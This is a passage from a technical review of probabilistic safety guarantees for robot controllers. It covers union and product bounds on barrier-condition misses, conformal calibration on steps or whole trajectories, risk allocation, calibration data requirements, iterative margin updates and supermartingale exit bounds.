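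Mestres and colleagues call h a probabilistic control barrier function if, at every safe state, some input satisfies the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − α. They also assume that the disturbance has the same distribution at every state and time. Because the requirement applies at every safe state, it holds however the robot got there, and the product bound for the whole mission follows. They then solve this bound for α to find the highest miss rate allowable for a mission of a given length.

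Checking that the per-step miss rate is at most α is difficult when the distribution of the disturbance is unknown. One sufficient condition uses only the mean and variance of h(x_{t+1}) − (1 − γ)·h(x_t), the margin by which the robot satisfies the barrier condition. The mean must be at least √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations above zero, which is 3 standard deviations for α = 0.1, about 10 for α = 0.01 and 100 for α = 0.0001. If the engineer knew that the margin was Gaussian, 1.3, 2.3 and 3.7 would be enough. An engineer who knows only the mean and variance therefore needs a much larger mean margin, relative to its standard deviation, to protect a longer mission by lowering α.

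Their other conditions replace this knowledge with recorded disturbances. Because the sample may be unrepresentative, the miss rate is at most α only with confidence 1 − β. Mestres and colleagues apply the union bound to β as well, so the confidence for a mission of T steps becomes 1 − Tβ. With β = 0.01, it is 80% after 20 steps and zero after 100, so a longer mission weakens both the guarantee and the confidence in it.

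### A guarantee can decay while the robot stays safe

These bounds are all upper limits on the probability of an exit. If (1 − α)^T is 0.00004, the probability of an exit is at most 0.99996, which is consistent with a robot that is perfectly safe or one that is nearly certain to crash.

Mestres and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot walking along a corridor one metre wide while random sideways disturbances pushed it off course. With α = 0.1 and 20 steps, the product bound guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.12, so up to 88% of runs could have left the corridor. In 400 runs with each version of the filter, far fewer did. Mestres and colleagues attribute this gap to limited knowledge of the disturbance, to approximations in their conditions, and to checking each state separately instead of the whole trajectory. On a real robot crossing a ramp covered with slippery plates, one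 version of their filter succeeded in four of five runs. With no filter, or with one that ignored the disturbance, the robot consistently left the permitted strip.

Part of the gap exists because the true miss rate can be well below α. Trakas and colleagues set α to 0.30 in their experiments, so the product bound falls below one half after two steps. In one simulated run through a maze, however, the error exceeded the margin at only 12% of the steps.

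The rest arises because a miss does not always cause an exit. A robot that spends most of its time in the middle of wide corridors can have hundreds of misses without touching a wall.

A lower per-step miss rate does not always mean fewer unsafe episodes. Kushwaha and Biron tested learned policies for two simulated running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, with a speed limit as the safety constraint. The barrier condition failed at 1.9% of Walker's steps and 4.8% of HalfCheetah's, but Walker broke the speed limit in 80% of its episodes and HalfCheetah in 28%. If HalfCheetah's failures had been independent and each had broken the limit, fewer than 1% of its episodes would have lasted 100 steps without a violation.

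Their quadrotors were even safer. They came close enough to a limit for an error larger than the margin to matter on at most 3% of steps, and the barrier condition failed on at most 0.1% of all steps. Under normal conditions, the quadrotors never violated a constraint that the filter protected, and the same policies remained safe when Kushwaha and Biron reduced the margin to zero.

For some systems, the true probability of staying safe does fall towards zero. Mestres and colleagues note that this happens when disturbances have no upper limit, because one will eventually be large enough to push the robot out of the safe set from wherever it is. The product bound is the same for such a robot as for one that never crashes.

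## Dividing a failure budget across the steps

An engineer can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the risk that the hospital will accept. Suppose the mission failure budget is δ = 0.01, so at most one ten-minute delivery in 100 may involve an exit. The delivery has T = 6,000 steps. The engineer divides the budget by the number of steps and calibrates the margin at a miss rate of α = δ/T, about 1.7 in a million. By the union bound,

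P(at least one miss in T steps) ≤ Tα = δ.

If the filter always has an admissible input, an exit requires a miss, so the probability of an exit is also at most 1%. Control engineers often call the union bound Boole's inequality, and statisticians call dividing the budget by T a Bonferroni correction.

### Why a marginal miss rate is enough

The union bound holds however the events depend on one another, so it works with the marginal miss rate that conformal prediction supplies. In the corridor with the raised strip, where the product bound failed, the union bound limits the failure probability only to 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is correct but uninformative. With a budget of δ = 0.05, the engineer would calibrate at α = 0.05/100 = 0.0005. Since strip crossings make up 1% of all steps, the margin must then cover the error in at least 95% of crossings.

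The engineer can use the same margin at every step. If the calibration set consists of one random step from each of many drives, the miss rate holds on average over the steps of a new drive. Multiplying this rate by T, the number of steps in a drive, gives an upper bound on the expected number of misses. The same bound applies to the probability of at least one miss, because that probability is never larger than the expected number.

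This generality loosens the bound only slightly when Tα is small. With δ = 0.05 and 6,000 steps, the union bound guarantees a 95% probability of no miss, while the product bound would give 95.12% if the miss rate were conditional. The two never differ by more than δ²/2. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives an example with a larger budget, in which each of four steps has a miss rate of 5.5%. The union bound on the probability of any miss is 22%, and independence would lower it to 20.3%. When Tα reaches 1, the union bound guarantees nothing, whereas the product bound still gives a probability of no miss of about 0.37.

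### Planners that use the union bound

The design came to robotics from forecasting. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes CF-RNN, a forecaster that treats each future time step as a separate prediction and applies the Bonferroni correction to all of them. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues built the same correction into a controller and proved the controller safe for a whole mission.

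The planner of Lindemann and colleagues has an exact model of its own vehicle's motion, but it must rely on a neural network to predict where the pedestrians around it will go. Calibration on recorded trajectories gives each prediction a radius that the error exceeds with a probability of at most δ/T. The planner then keeps the vehicle at least this radius, plus a safety distance, away from each predicted position. This is the tightened barrier condition with γ = 1. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the pedestrians do not react to the vehicle, so the errors don't depend on the margin. This avoids the circularity that Trakas and colleagues describe, but real pedestrians may well react, for example by stepping aside for a car.

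Lindemann and colleagues prove two theorems. In the first, the planner computes all T inputs at the start and never revises them. If it finds a plan that respects every radius, the mission is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The radii for distant steps are large, so such a plan is cautious or may not exist. In the second theorem, the planner computes a new plan at every step and carries out only its first input. The proof then requires only that the T one-step prediction errors stay within their radii, which are much smaller. The guarantee is again 1 − δ, provided that a plan exists at every step, which they assume.

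The first test of the method used three pedestrians from a crowd simulator called ORCA, with 2,000 calibration trajectories, T = 20 and δ = 0.05. Each step was allowed a miss rate of 0.25%, so each radius was the fifth largest of the 2,000 calibration errors. On 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%, against a guarantee of 95%), all 20 predictions made at the start had errors within their radii. Re-planning at every step lowered the average cost, which was based on squared speed, from 414 to 367.

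The result also suggests that misses cluster strongly. Independent misses would have affected about 24 of the 500 trajectories, but only two had any. Clustering is plausible because a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly will be far from the predicted path for several steps in a row.

In the second test, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. Calibration used 1,500 trajectories, and one of the 100 test runs violated the safety distance. If the true violation rate were 5%, the probability of at most one violation in 100 runs would be about 4%. The one-step predictions stayed within their radii 99.985% of the time, against a required 99.83%.

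However, the union bound for these runs is 10%, not 5%. Each run lasted 30 seconds with two decisions per second, so T was 60, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the budget by 30 because they had few calibration trajectories, which allowed a miss rate of 0.05/30 at each of the 60 steps. They had just enough trajectories to divide by 60, but would have had to use the largest calibration error as the radius instead of the second largest. They also made two changes that the theorem does not cover. For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest radius from any point in the run, and they let the planner relax the safety constraint because its model of the car differed from CARLA's.

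*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applies the union bound to simulated cars in changing traffic. Before each episode, the method forecasts a "context", such as traffic density, and surrounds it with a conformal set that misses the true context with probability α. At each step, it also predicts a lower bound on the clearance, and the actual clearance falls below this bound with probability at most q. The car therefore keeps its required clearance over a block of m steps with probability at least 1 − α − mq. Adding the failure bounds for all the blocks in a T-step mission gives a total failure probability of at most ⌈T/m⌉(α + mq), a bound that grows linearly with time.

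With α = 0.05, q = 0.001 and m = 10, this bound reaches 60% after 100 steps. Within a single episode, the context does not change, so α counts only once and the bound tightens to α + Tq, or 15%. In a simulated merging task with frequent context changes, the full method reduced the collision rate from 17.5% to 0.2%. Without the conformal set, the rate was 2.0%.

### How much calibration data a long mission needs

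With α = δ/T, the minimum calibration size for a finite margin, n ≥ (1 − α)/α, becomes n ≥ T/δ − 1, so it grows in proportion to the length of the mission. *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) makes the same point about forecasts of long time series: if δ/T is below 1/(n + 1), the corrected intervals are always infinitely wide. For a robot that acts ten times a second, the minimum numbers of calibration errors are:

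| Mission | Steps T | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 1,999 | 9,999 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 119,999 | 599,999 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 719,999 | 3,599,999 |
| 1 year | 315 million | 6.3 billion | 32 billion |

The robot records 600,000 steps in less than 17 hours, but these come from only 100 ten-minute deliveries. Steps from different deliveries are not exchangeable if, for example, the floor was wet during only some of them. If each error has to come from a separate delivery, collecting 600,000 errors takes 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of continuous driving.

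If the calibration set has only the minimum number of errors, the margin equals the largest of them, so one faulty sensor reading can determine it. If the errors are independent, the margin's true miss rate exceeds the target of δ/T in 37% of calibration sets and is more than twice the target in 14%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most δ/T needs about 1.8 million errors.

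Simpler formulas for such a confidence guarantee require even more data. Lindemann and colleagues give two in their survey of conformal prediction. One would need over 500 billion errors here, and the other, which suits small miss rates better, would need about 9 million. If each of the 6,000 steps has its own margin, the probabilities of an unlucky calibration also add up, as Calafiore shows. Even the exact calculation then requires about 7 million errors per margin.

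Official safety targets can be far stricter than 1% per delivery. In civil aviation, guidance for large aircraft limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Divided over 36,000 steps, this allows a miss rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, and a finite margin then requires 3.6 × 10¹³ calibration errors. Collecting them at ten per second would take a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, assuming they are all exchangeable. The comparison is harsh because most misses are harmless, but this design limits exits only by limiting misses. Aircraft designers instead work from the failure rates of separate components, which they can measure.

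### Spending the budget where it helps most

The steps don't need equal shares of the budget. If the miss rate at step t is α_t, the union bound requires only that α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T ≤ δ. Choosing these shares is called risk allocation. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, illustrate it with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% probability of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so the driver should take most of the risk at the corner.

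Their planner assumes Gaussian disturbances with a known variance, so it can convert any share of the risk directly into a margin and optimise the shares together with the path. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) describes an iterative version. The algorithm finds the best inputs for fixed shares, then checks which constraints the solution touches and updates the shares. A constraint that the solution does not touch has more risk than it needs, so the algorithm can reassign some of it to other constraints. It repeats these steps until the cost stops improving.

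Risk allocation can also reduce the amount of calibration data the hospital robot needs. Suppose a delivery has at most 60 steps in or near doorways, and the rest of the route is wide enough for the 20 cm margin that follows from the robot's top speed. That margin has no misses, so the doorway steps can share the whole budget. With δ = 0.01, each doorway step can have a miss rate of 1 in 6,000, and the minimum number of calibration errors falls from 599,999 to 5,999.

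Calafiore tested different allocations on a simulated system in which a controller had to choose the largest constant input that would keep the output below a limit for four steps. All three allocations used the same total budget of 22% and 120 calibration runs:

| Shares for steps 1 to 4 | Mean input | Mean probability of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| 5.5% each | 0.333 | 1.2% |
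| 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

Giving more of the budget to the later steps allowed an input almost 50% larger than giving more to the earlier ones, but made a violation seven times as likely. All three violation rates are far below 22%, partly because 22% is an upper limit that must hold with more than 90% confidence after only 120 runs.

An engineer who uses conformal margins must fix each step's share of the failure budget before looking at the calibration errors. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lets a route planner use a different confidence level at each step and bounds the total risk by the sum of the individual risks. Its theorem assumes that each level holds. But the planner uses the calibration errors to compute a confidence for each location, then picks a route from those values, and ordinary conformal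 prediction does not guarantee levels chosen this way.

### Why no division lasts forever

Unequal shares seem to offer a guarantee for unlimited time. If the share at step t is

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²),

the shares add up to exactly δ over infinitely many steps, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The probability of ever having a miss would then be at most δ.

The problem is again the size of the calibration set. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,500, as in the CARLA test, the margin is finite only if a step's share of the failure budget is at least 1/1,501. The share is 1/1,184 at step 6 and 1/1,612 at step 7, so the margin is infinite from step 7 onwards. A robot that acts ten times a second would reach step 7 in less than a second.

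Other series do not solve this, because every step with a finite margin needs a share of at least 1/(n + 1). A budget of δ therefore covers at most δ(n + 1) such steps. In the example the limit is 75 steps, which equal shares already reach. Collecting data during the mission hardly helps. If every step added one usable error to the calibration set, the smallest possible shares would be 1/1,501, 1/1,502, 1/1,503 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the budget of 0.05 would still run out, after 76 steps instead of 75.

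An engineer who knew the distribution of the errors could continue for much longer. If the errors were Gaussian, the margin for δ_t would be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean at the first step and only 8.9 after a year of continuous driving. The margin would still grow without limit, so eventually no corridor would be wide enough. Without knowing the distribution, the engineer could learn almost nothing from 1,500 recorded errors about an error that occurs once in a million steps.

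### Shorter time steps make the bound worse

The number of steps in a ten-minute delivery depends on how often the filter runs. At 100 steps per second, T is 60,000, and the minimum calibration set for δ = 0.01 grows from 600,000 errors to 6 million, although the robot, the floor and the walls are the same.

Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, analysed this effect for planners that add up collision probabilities at points along a path. With Gaussian disturbances, every point has a collision probability of at least some small ε, so the sum over k points is at least kε. As the points get closer together, the sum tends to infinity and the corresponding product estimate of the collision probability tends to 1, whatever the true probability is. In one set of two-dimensional simulations, the true collision probability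 was 1.01%, but the sum gave 22.67% and the product formula gave 20.35%. A planner with a limit of 1.1% would have rejected these paths under either formula.

A third method, which estimates the collision probability at each point given no earlier collision, came much closer, at 2.04%. But its approximations can err in either direction, whereas the sum always overestimates the risk at the points it covers. For a robot in three dimensions with controlled acceleration, the third method gave an average of 0.59% when the true average was 0.66%.

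Ono and colleagues consider the union bound much less wasteful than Janson and colleagues do. They acknowledge that if all N constraints always fail together, the true risk is only δ/N. But they argue that a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions at others, and that if failures are roughly independent, a budget of 1% corresponds to a true risk of about 0.99%. Their argument is reasonable for an aircraft that passes a few separate obstacles, but much less so for a robot that acts ten times a second, because its successive errors come from the same floor and load. The clustering in the ORCA test also supports Janson and colleagues.

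Under a barrier condition, running the filter ten times as often reduces the error at each step but also requires a smaller γ. To match the earlier limit of 20% per step, the clearance may now fall by only about 2.2% per step. With a margin of 3 cm and γ = 0.2, the stationary robot kept 15 cm from the wall. At the faster rate, if the errors all point in the same direction, the margin falls to 0.3 cm and the distance is about the same, at 14 cm. If the errors are independent, they shrink only with the square root of the time step, so the margin is 0.95 cm and the distance is 43 cm. Neither distance includes the extra margin needed for a miss rate ten times smaller.

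The engineer can avoid this dependence on the time step by scoring errors over longer intervals. If each score is the largest error in one second, a ten-minute delivery has 600 scores however often the filter runs. If each score is the largest error in a whole delivery, a failure budget of 1% requires only 99 recorded deliveries.

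## Calibrating on whole trajectories

Suppose the hospital has complete recordings of n earlier deliveries. For each delivery, the engineer computes the error at every step and keeps only the largest,

S = max(E_0, E_1, …, E_{T−1}).

This number is the delivery's score. The margin c is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of the n scores, as in split conformal prediction, but each data point is a whole delivery instead of a step. If the next delivery is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its score is at most c with probability at least 1 − δ.

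If the score is at most c, the error stays within the margin at every step, so the induction for bounded errors applies to the whole delivery. The robot therefore stays in the safe set for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the filter always has an admissible input. The guarantee depends on a single event, so the engineer doesn't need to add up per-step probabilities.

The errors within a delivery can depend on one another in any way. In the corridor with the raised strip, every recorded delivery crosses the strip, so every score is large and the margin is large enough to cover the errors there. If one delivery in 100 carries a badly balanced load, only about one score in 100 is large, and with a budget of 2% the margin can usually be smaller than that score.

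For δ = 0.01, a finite margin requires 99 deliveries, regardless of T. The robot can record 99 ten-minute deliveries in 16.5 hours, whereas calibrating at δ/T with one step from each delivery would take more than 11 years.

With only 99 recordings, the margin is the largest error in any of them, and the probability that a new delivery's error exceeds it may well be above 1%. If the deliveries are independent, an engineer needs 299 recordings, or about 50 hours of driving, to be 95% confident that this probability is at most 1%.

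The number of recordings stays the same for longer missions, but each recording takes longer and its largest error tends to grow. If the errors were independent and Gaussian, the margin that the error never exceeds in 99% of missions would be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean for ten minutes, 5.0 for an hour and 6.5 for a year.

### Conformal robustness

Hsu and Tsukamoto apply this idea in continuous time. Their score for a run is the greatest length of the model-error vector f − f̂ at any moment between 0 and T, and q is the conformal quantile of these scores. The filter then requires

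(∂h/∂x)·f̂(x, u) + γ·h(x) ≥ ‖∂h/∂x‖·q.

If the model were exact, the left-hand side would have to be at least zero. The right-hand side is the margin, because an error of length q can reduce the rate of change of h by at most q times the steepness of h. Hsu and Tsukamoto call h a conformally robust control barrier function if, for every value q might take, every state has a permitted input that satisfies this condition. This is a strong assumption for a robot with limited motors, since an unlucky calibration set can produce a very large q.

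If the error stays within q, then h(x(t)) ≥ e^{−γt}·h(x(0)) up to time T. This is the continuous-time version of the bound (1 − γ)^t·h(x_0). The theorem therefore guarantees that a run starting in the safe set stays there until T with probability at least 1 − δ.

Hsu and Tsukamoto tested the method on four simulated systems, with models learned from data. Two tests concerned safety and two concerned stability. In the stability tests, the controller used a Lyapunov function, which must shrink at a set rate so that the system settles at its target.

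| System | Property | Horizon | δ | Quantile q | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Stability | 5 s | 0.10 | 0.196 | 30 |
| Car following another car | Safety | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.102 | 30 |
| Car steering around an obstacle | Safety | 10 s | 0.10 | 0.554 | not reported |
| Cart balancing a pole | Stability | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.144 | 100 |

In the car-following task, the rear car tried to reach 20 m/s behind a leader travelling at 15 m/s, while keeping at least one second's driving distance. With γ = 2, the margin adds only about 7 cm to that distance when the gap is steady. In the simulations, only the controllers with a conformal margin met their requirements. But there were too few runs to check the stated probabilities. If the true failure rate in the car-following task were exactly 5%, all 30 runs would still succeed with probability 21%.

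For the last two systems, a neural network learned the barrier or Lyapunov function, so it may satisfy the condition only approximately. Hsu and Tsukamoto handle this with a second calibration, which scores each run by its largest violation of the condition. If that violation is at most ρ, the bound becomes

h(x(t)) ≥ e^{−γt}·h(x(0)) − ρ(1 − e^{−γt})/γ,

and the failure probabilities of the two calibrations add up. As with input-to-state safety, h can now fall to −ρ/γ, so this bound alone does not keep the system in the original safe set.

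### Scaling errors that grow with time

A single margin for the whole run is wasteful if some errors are usually much larger than others. A planner that forecasts pedestrians' positions may be off by 10 cm at the next step and by a metre 20 steps ahead. The largest error then nearly always comes from the forecast 20 steps ahead, and the planner has to keep more than a metre away even from a position it can predict to within 10 cm.

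Dividing each error by a typical size σ_t before taking the maximum lets the margin vary between steps. If the conformal quantile of the scaled scores is R, the margin at step t is R·σ_t. With R = 1.5 and typical errors of 10 cm for the nearest forecast and 100 cm for the most distant one, the planner keeps margins of 15 cm and 150 cm. The guarantee remains 1 − δ for the whole run, as long as the engineer chooses σ_t without looking at the calibration runs.

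Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, describe a method by Cleaveland and co-workers that optimises these scales by solving a linear complementarity program, a set of linear conditions in which at least one variable of each pair must be zero. The program grows quickly with the number of runs, so Vogel and colleagues instead estimate the mean and covariance of the error at each step from a separate set of runs. Their score is in effect the largest error, measured in standard deviations.

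*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) divides by the largest error in the training data. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller computes a plan at every step and carries out only its first input. In the shrinking-horizon version, each plan extends to the end of the mission, so on a 20-step mission the planner makes 20 forecasts at the first step, 19 at the second and so on, 210 in total. A single score covers all 210 forecasts. A union bound over them with δ = 0.1 would need at least 2,099 calibration runs, and Stamouli and colleagues had 610.

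Covering all the forecasts at once also removes an assumption from the earlier planner of Lindemann and colleagues, whose guarantee held only if a plan existed at every step. A destination that was safe under one forecast can be unsafe under the next, which may leave the robot with no plan. But if all 210 forecasts are within their margins, the pedestrian's position at a given step must lie where the successive forecasts for that step overlap. The robot needs to avoid only this overlap, which cannot grow as new forecasts arrive. Therefore, if the planner finds a plan at the first step, it will have one at every later step.

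In a simulation with three pedestrians and a horizon of 2.5 seconds, 973 of 1,000 test runs stayed within the margins, compared with 984 for Lindemann and colleagues' margins. The lower count suggests tighter margins, but both counts are well above the required 900. For a joint score with 610 calibration runs, coverage should be about 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain 97.3%, so the test runs may have differed from the calibration runs, or the count may have included only some of the forecasts.

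### Longer runs and repeated missions

A guarantee for T steps does not cover step T + 1. The simplest extension is to treat a long run as M blocks of T steps each. The probability of an exit during the run is then at most Mδ, by the union bound. With ten-minute blocks and δ = 0.01, this bound is 6% for an hour. A day has 144 blocks, so the bound exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

Each block also starts where the previous one ended, so the calibration data must include such starting points. The engineer could pick one random block from each of many recorded days. To keep the risk for a whole day at 1%, the risk allowed per block must be 0.01/144, which requires 14,399 recorded days, or 39 years. Scoring each day as a single run requires only 99 days. For a year of continuous driving, the same approach requires 99 robots that each run for a year under the same conditions. This approach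 cannot cover unlimited time because nobody can record an infinite run, and if the errors are independent and have no upper limit, no finite margin would cover one.

The risk also accumulates when a fleet repeats short missions. Suppose the margin is the largest of 99 scores and the robots make m further deliveries. None of these has a miss only if the largest of all 99 + m scores belongs to a recorded delivery. If all the deliveries are exchangeable and there are no ties, the probability of this is

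99/(99 + m).

The probability that no delivery has a miss falls to one half after 99 deliveries and to 9% after 1,000. This is slower than 0.99^m because, as with single steps, the probability is an average over calibration sets. The expected number of deliveries with a miss still grows by one for every 100 deliveries. A hospital whose robots make 400 deliveries a day should expect four of them to have a miss, although most misses will not cause a collision. Limiting the risk of any miss in 1,000 deliveries to 1% would take 99,000 recordings.

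### A new margin changes the errors

All these guarantees assume that the next run resembles the recorded ones. But the engineer records the calibration runs before setting the new margin, and that margin makes the robot drive differently. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the scores remain exchangeable even if the control inputs differ between runs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple example that this assumption can fail completely.

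The state in their example is a single number x, which starts between 0 and 1 and is safe as long as x ≥ 0. The model is ẋ = u, but the true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so the model has the wrong sign for the effect of the input. During calibration the input is always −0.3, which in reality moves x away from the boundary, and every run is safe. Over two seconds, 90% of runs have a largest error of at most 1.34. With this value as the margin and γ = 0.5, the filter requires

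u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x.

In the model, such an input pushes x away from the boundary, but in reality it pushes x towards it. Every run leaves the safe set within 1.2 seconds. The error is proportional to the input, and the filter's input is much larger than in the calibration runs, so the error exceeds the margin from the start.

The example is extreme, but Kushwaha and Biron found the same kind of sign error in a learned quadrotor model. Milder cases can be harmless. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repeated Hsu and Tsukamoto's pendulum task with a simpler model, a margin calibrated only once still performed well.

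An engineer can check for this problem by freezing the filter and recording new deliveries with it. If 299 new deliveries all stay within the margin, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of further deliveries will exceed it. If any of the 299 exceed it, the engineer may need a larger margin, which changes the robot's behaviour again.

### Errors that do not depend on the filter

In some systems, the problem does not arise. Vogel and colleagues consider linear systems with known matrices A and B and an unknown disturbance w,

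x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + w_t.

They split the state into a planned part z_t and a deviation e_t, and a fixed feedback gain K corrects the deviation. It then follows the equation

e_{t+1} = (A + BK)·e_t + w_t,

which does not contain the planned input. The engineer can therefore compute the deviations from recorded disturbances before choosing a plan, and they stay the same however much the margin changes the plan. The disturbances may be correlated over time within a run, as long as the runs themselves are independent.

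Vogel and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum, with a horizon of 100 steps, δ = 0.1 and 500 calibration runs. In a version where the controller received only noisy measurements, the margins covered 92.3% of 1,000 new runs, and the pendulum stayed within its limits in 99% of them. This version also requires samples of the measurement noise, which are hard to obtain separately in practice.

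They also compared their margins with the much larger ones from a union bound that used Chebyshev's inequality, which relies only on the mean and variance. They calibrated 120 steps to allow for plans that extend past the horizon, and over that many steps this bound gives a margin of 49 standard deviations. If the errors were Gaussian, a union bound would need only 3.8. Most of the difference therefore comes from how little Chebyshev's inequality assumes about the distribution.

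Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, study a vehicle that measures its position with noise and has to estimate its velocity. The score is the largest difference between the true and the estimated state during a run. They compute their barrier function from the worst case over the remaining horizon, taking the input limits into account. The filter therefore has an admissible input wherever the function is smooth inside the resulting safe set. However, computing time on a standard grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

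With 500 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the margin on the estimate was 0.074. Jahanshahi and Chen enlarge it slightly to cover the time between measurements, so the guarantee applies throughout the five-second horizon. Their method repeats the calibration until the margin stops changing, but their example doesn't need this because the input affects the true and estimated velocities equally and cancels out of the error. In general, repeated calibration may never converge, and it gives no guarantee for the runs before it does.

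### Updating the margin in rounds

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues developed a method that gives a guarantee in every round. They first applied it to a car whose driving affects how pedestrians move (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*), and then to barrier filters in the 2026 paper. In each round, the robot completes a number of runs with the current margin c, and the engineer computes the quantile q of their scores. The next margin c′ must cover q plus the most that the scores could increase because of the change in margin:

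c′ ≥ q + κ·|c′ − c|.

Here κ bounds how much a run's score can change per unit change in the margin. The smallest solution is (q + κc)/(1 + κ) if q is below c. If q is above c, it is (q − κc)/(1 − κ), provided κ < 1. Suppose the current margin c is 10 cm and κ = 0.3. The next margin is 7.7 cm if the new runs give q = 7 cm, and 12.9 cm if they give q = 12 cm.

The correction relies on adversarially robust conformal prediction, a technique from a 2022 paper by Gendler and co-workers. Its guarantee holds even when an adversary alters the data by a limited amount, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues treat the change in the robot's behaviour as such an alteration. With a chosen confidence over the calibration data, a run in the next round stays safe up to time T with probability at least 1 − δ. For this to hold, the runs must start from the same distribution in every round, and the filter must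 always have an admissible input.

The most restrictive assumption is the bound κ. Deriving it requires Lipschitz constants for the model, the filter and the true dynamics, even though the true dynamics are unknown. The bound also contains a factor of about e^{ΛT}, where Λ limits how fast two nearby trajectories can separate. If Λ is 1 per second, this factor is about 150 for a five-second run, 160,000 for 12 seconds and more than 10²⁶⁰ for a ten-minute delivery. Convergence of the margin requires κ < 1/3, so a bound derived this way is useful only for short runs or systems whose trajectories hardly separate. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, with some loss of confidence.

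In the 2025 paper's simulations, κ was sometimes above 1, so the paper estimated it locally and treated it as a tuning parameter, which the theorem does not cover. The car's margin and cost still settled after a few rounds, and coverage stayed at the required level. That version also needs an initial margin already known to be safe.

The 2026 paper tests the barrier filter in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, a horizon of 12 seconds and δ = 0.1. Each of the 20 rounds had 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs. With κ = 0.3, the margin fell from 2.75 to 2.38 within about two rounds and covered the error in 99.8% of runs. A margin calibrated only once covered 66.8%, and one recalibrated every round without the correction covered 87.2%, both below the 90% target. No run left the safe set under any of the three methods, so this experiment doesn't show that the better coverage improved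 safety.

Coverage is high partly because the method requires 95% confidence in each round. With 200 runs, their formula selects the third-largest score as the quantile, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would select the 20th-largest. For a failure budget of 1%, the same formula would need about 15,000 runs per round. Over 20 rounds, the probability that the guarantee is valid in every round could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

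## Martingale bounds on the probability of an exit

A margin calibrated on whole deliveries still counts every miss as a failure, even though a robot that starts with 90 cm of clearance and loses at most 10 cm per miss can remain safe through nine misses. Martingale methods account for this by tracking the expected value of h, rather than the number of misses, and using it to bound the probability that h ever becomes negative.

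### Ville's inequality

The main tool is an inequality about supermartingales, random processes whose expected next value, given the past, is no larger than the present value. One example is the money of a gambler who plays only unfavourable games. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if such a process W is never negative, then for any λ > 0

P(W_t ≥ λ for some t) ≤ W_0/λ.

A gambler who starts with €10, cannot borrow and plays only fair games has at most a 10% chance of ever holding €100, however many games he plays and however he chooses his stakes.

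To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as he holds at least λ. Stopping does not make the games favourable, so his expected money after T games is still at most W_0. Let p be the probability that he has reached λ by then. He holds at least λ if he has reached it and at least zero otherwise, so his expected money is at least pλ. Hence pλ ≤ W_0. This bound holds for every T, so it also holds for unlimited time.

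### Two bounds on the exit probability

Ville's inequality bounds the probability that a process rises too high, but a robot is in danger when h falls. The inequality is therefore applied to B − h, which rises as h falls. Here B must be an upper limit on h, because the process must never be negative. An engineer can impose such a limit by capping the clearance at, say, 1 m, since a robot 5 m from the nearest wall is hardly safer than one 1 m away.

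Suppose first that h falls by at most d per step in expectation:

E[h(x_{t+1}) | past] ≥ h(x_t) − d.

Define

W_t = B − h(x_t) + (T − t)·d.

W is not negative at any step up to T, because h ≤ B. From one step to the next, the expected value of B − h rises by at most d, while the last term falls by exactly d, so W is a supermartingale. If the robot leaves the safe set at step t, then h(x_t) < 0 and W_t > B. Ville's inequality with λ = B gives

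P(exit within T steps) ≤ W_0/B = 1 − (h(x_0) − dT)/B.

The other common assumption is that the barrier condition holds in expectation:

E[h(x_{t+1}) | past] ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_t), with 0 < γ < 1.

Here the right process is W_t = B·(1 − γ)^{−T} − h(x_t)·(1 − γ)^{−t}. It is again a supermartingale that stays non-negative up to step T, and an exit pushes it above B·(1 − γ)^{−T}. Therefore

P(exit within T steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)^T·h(x_0)/B.

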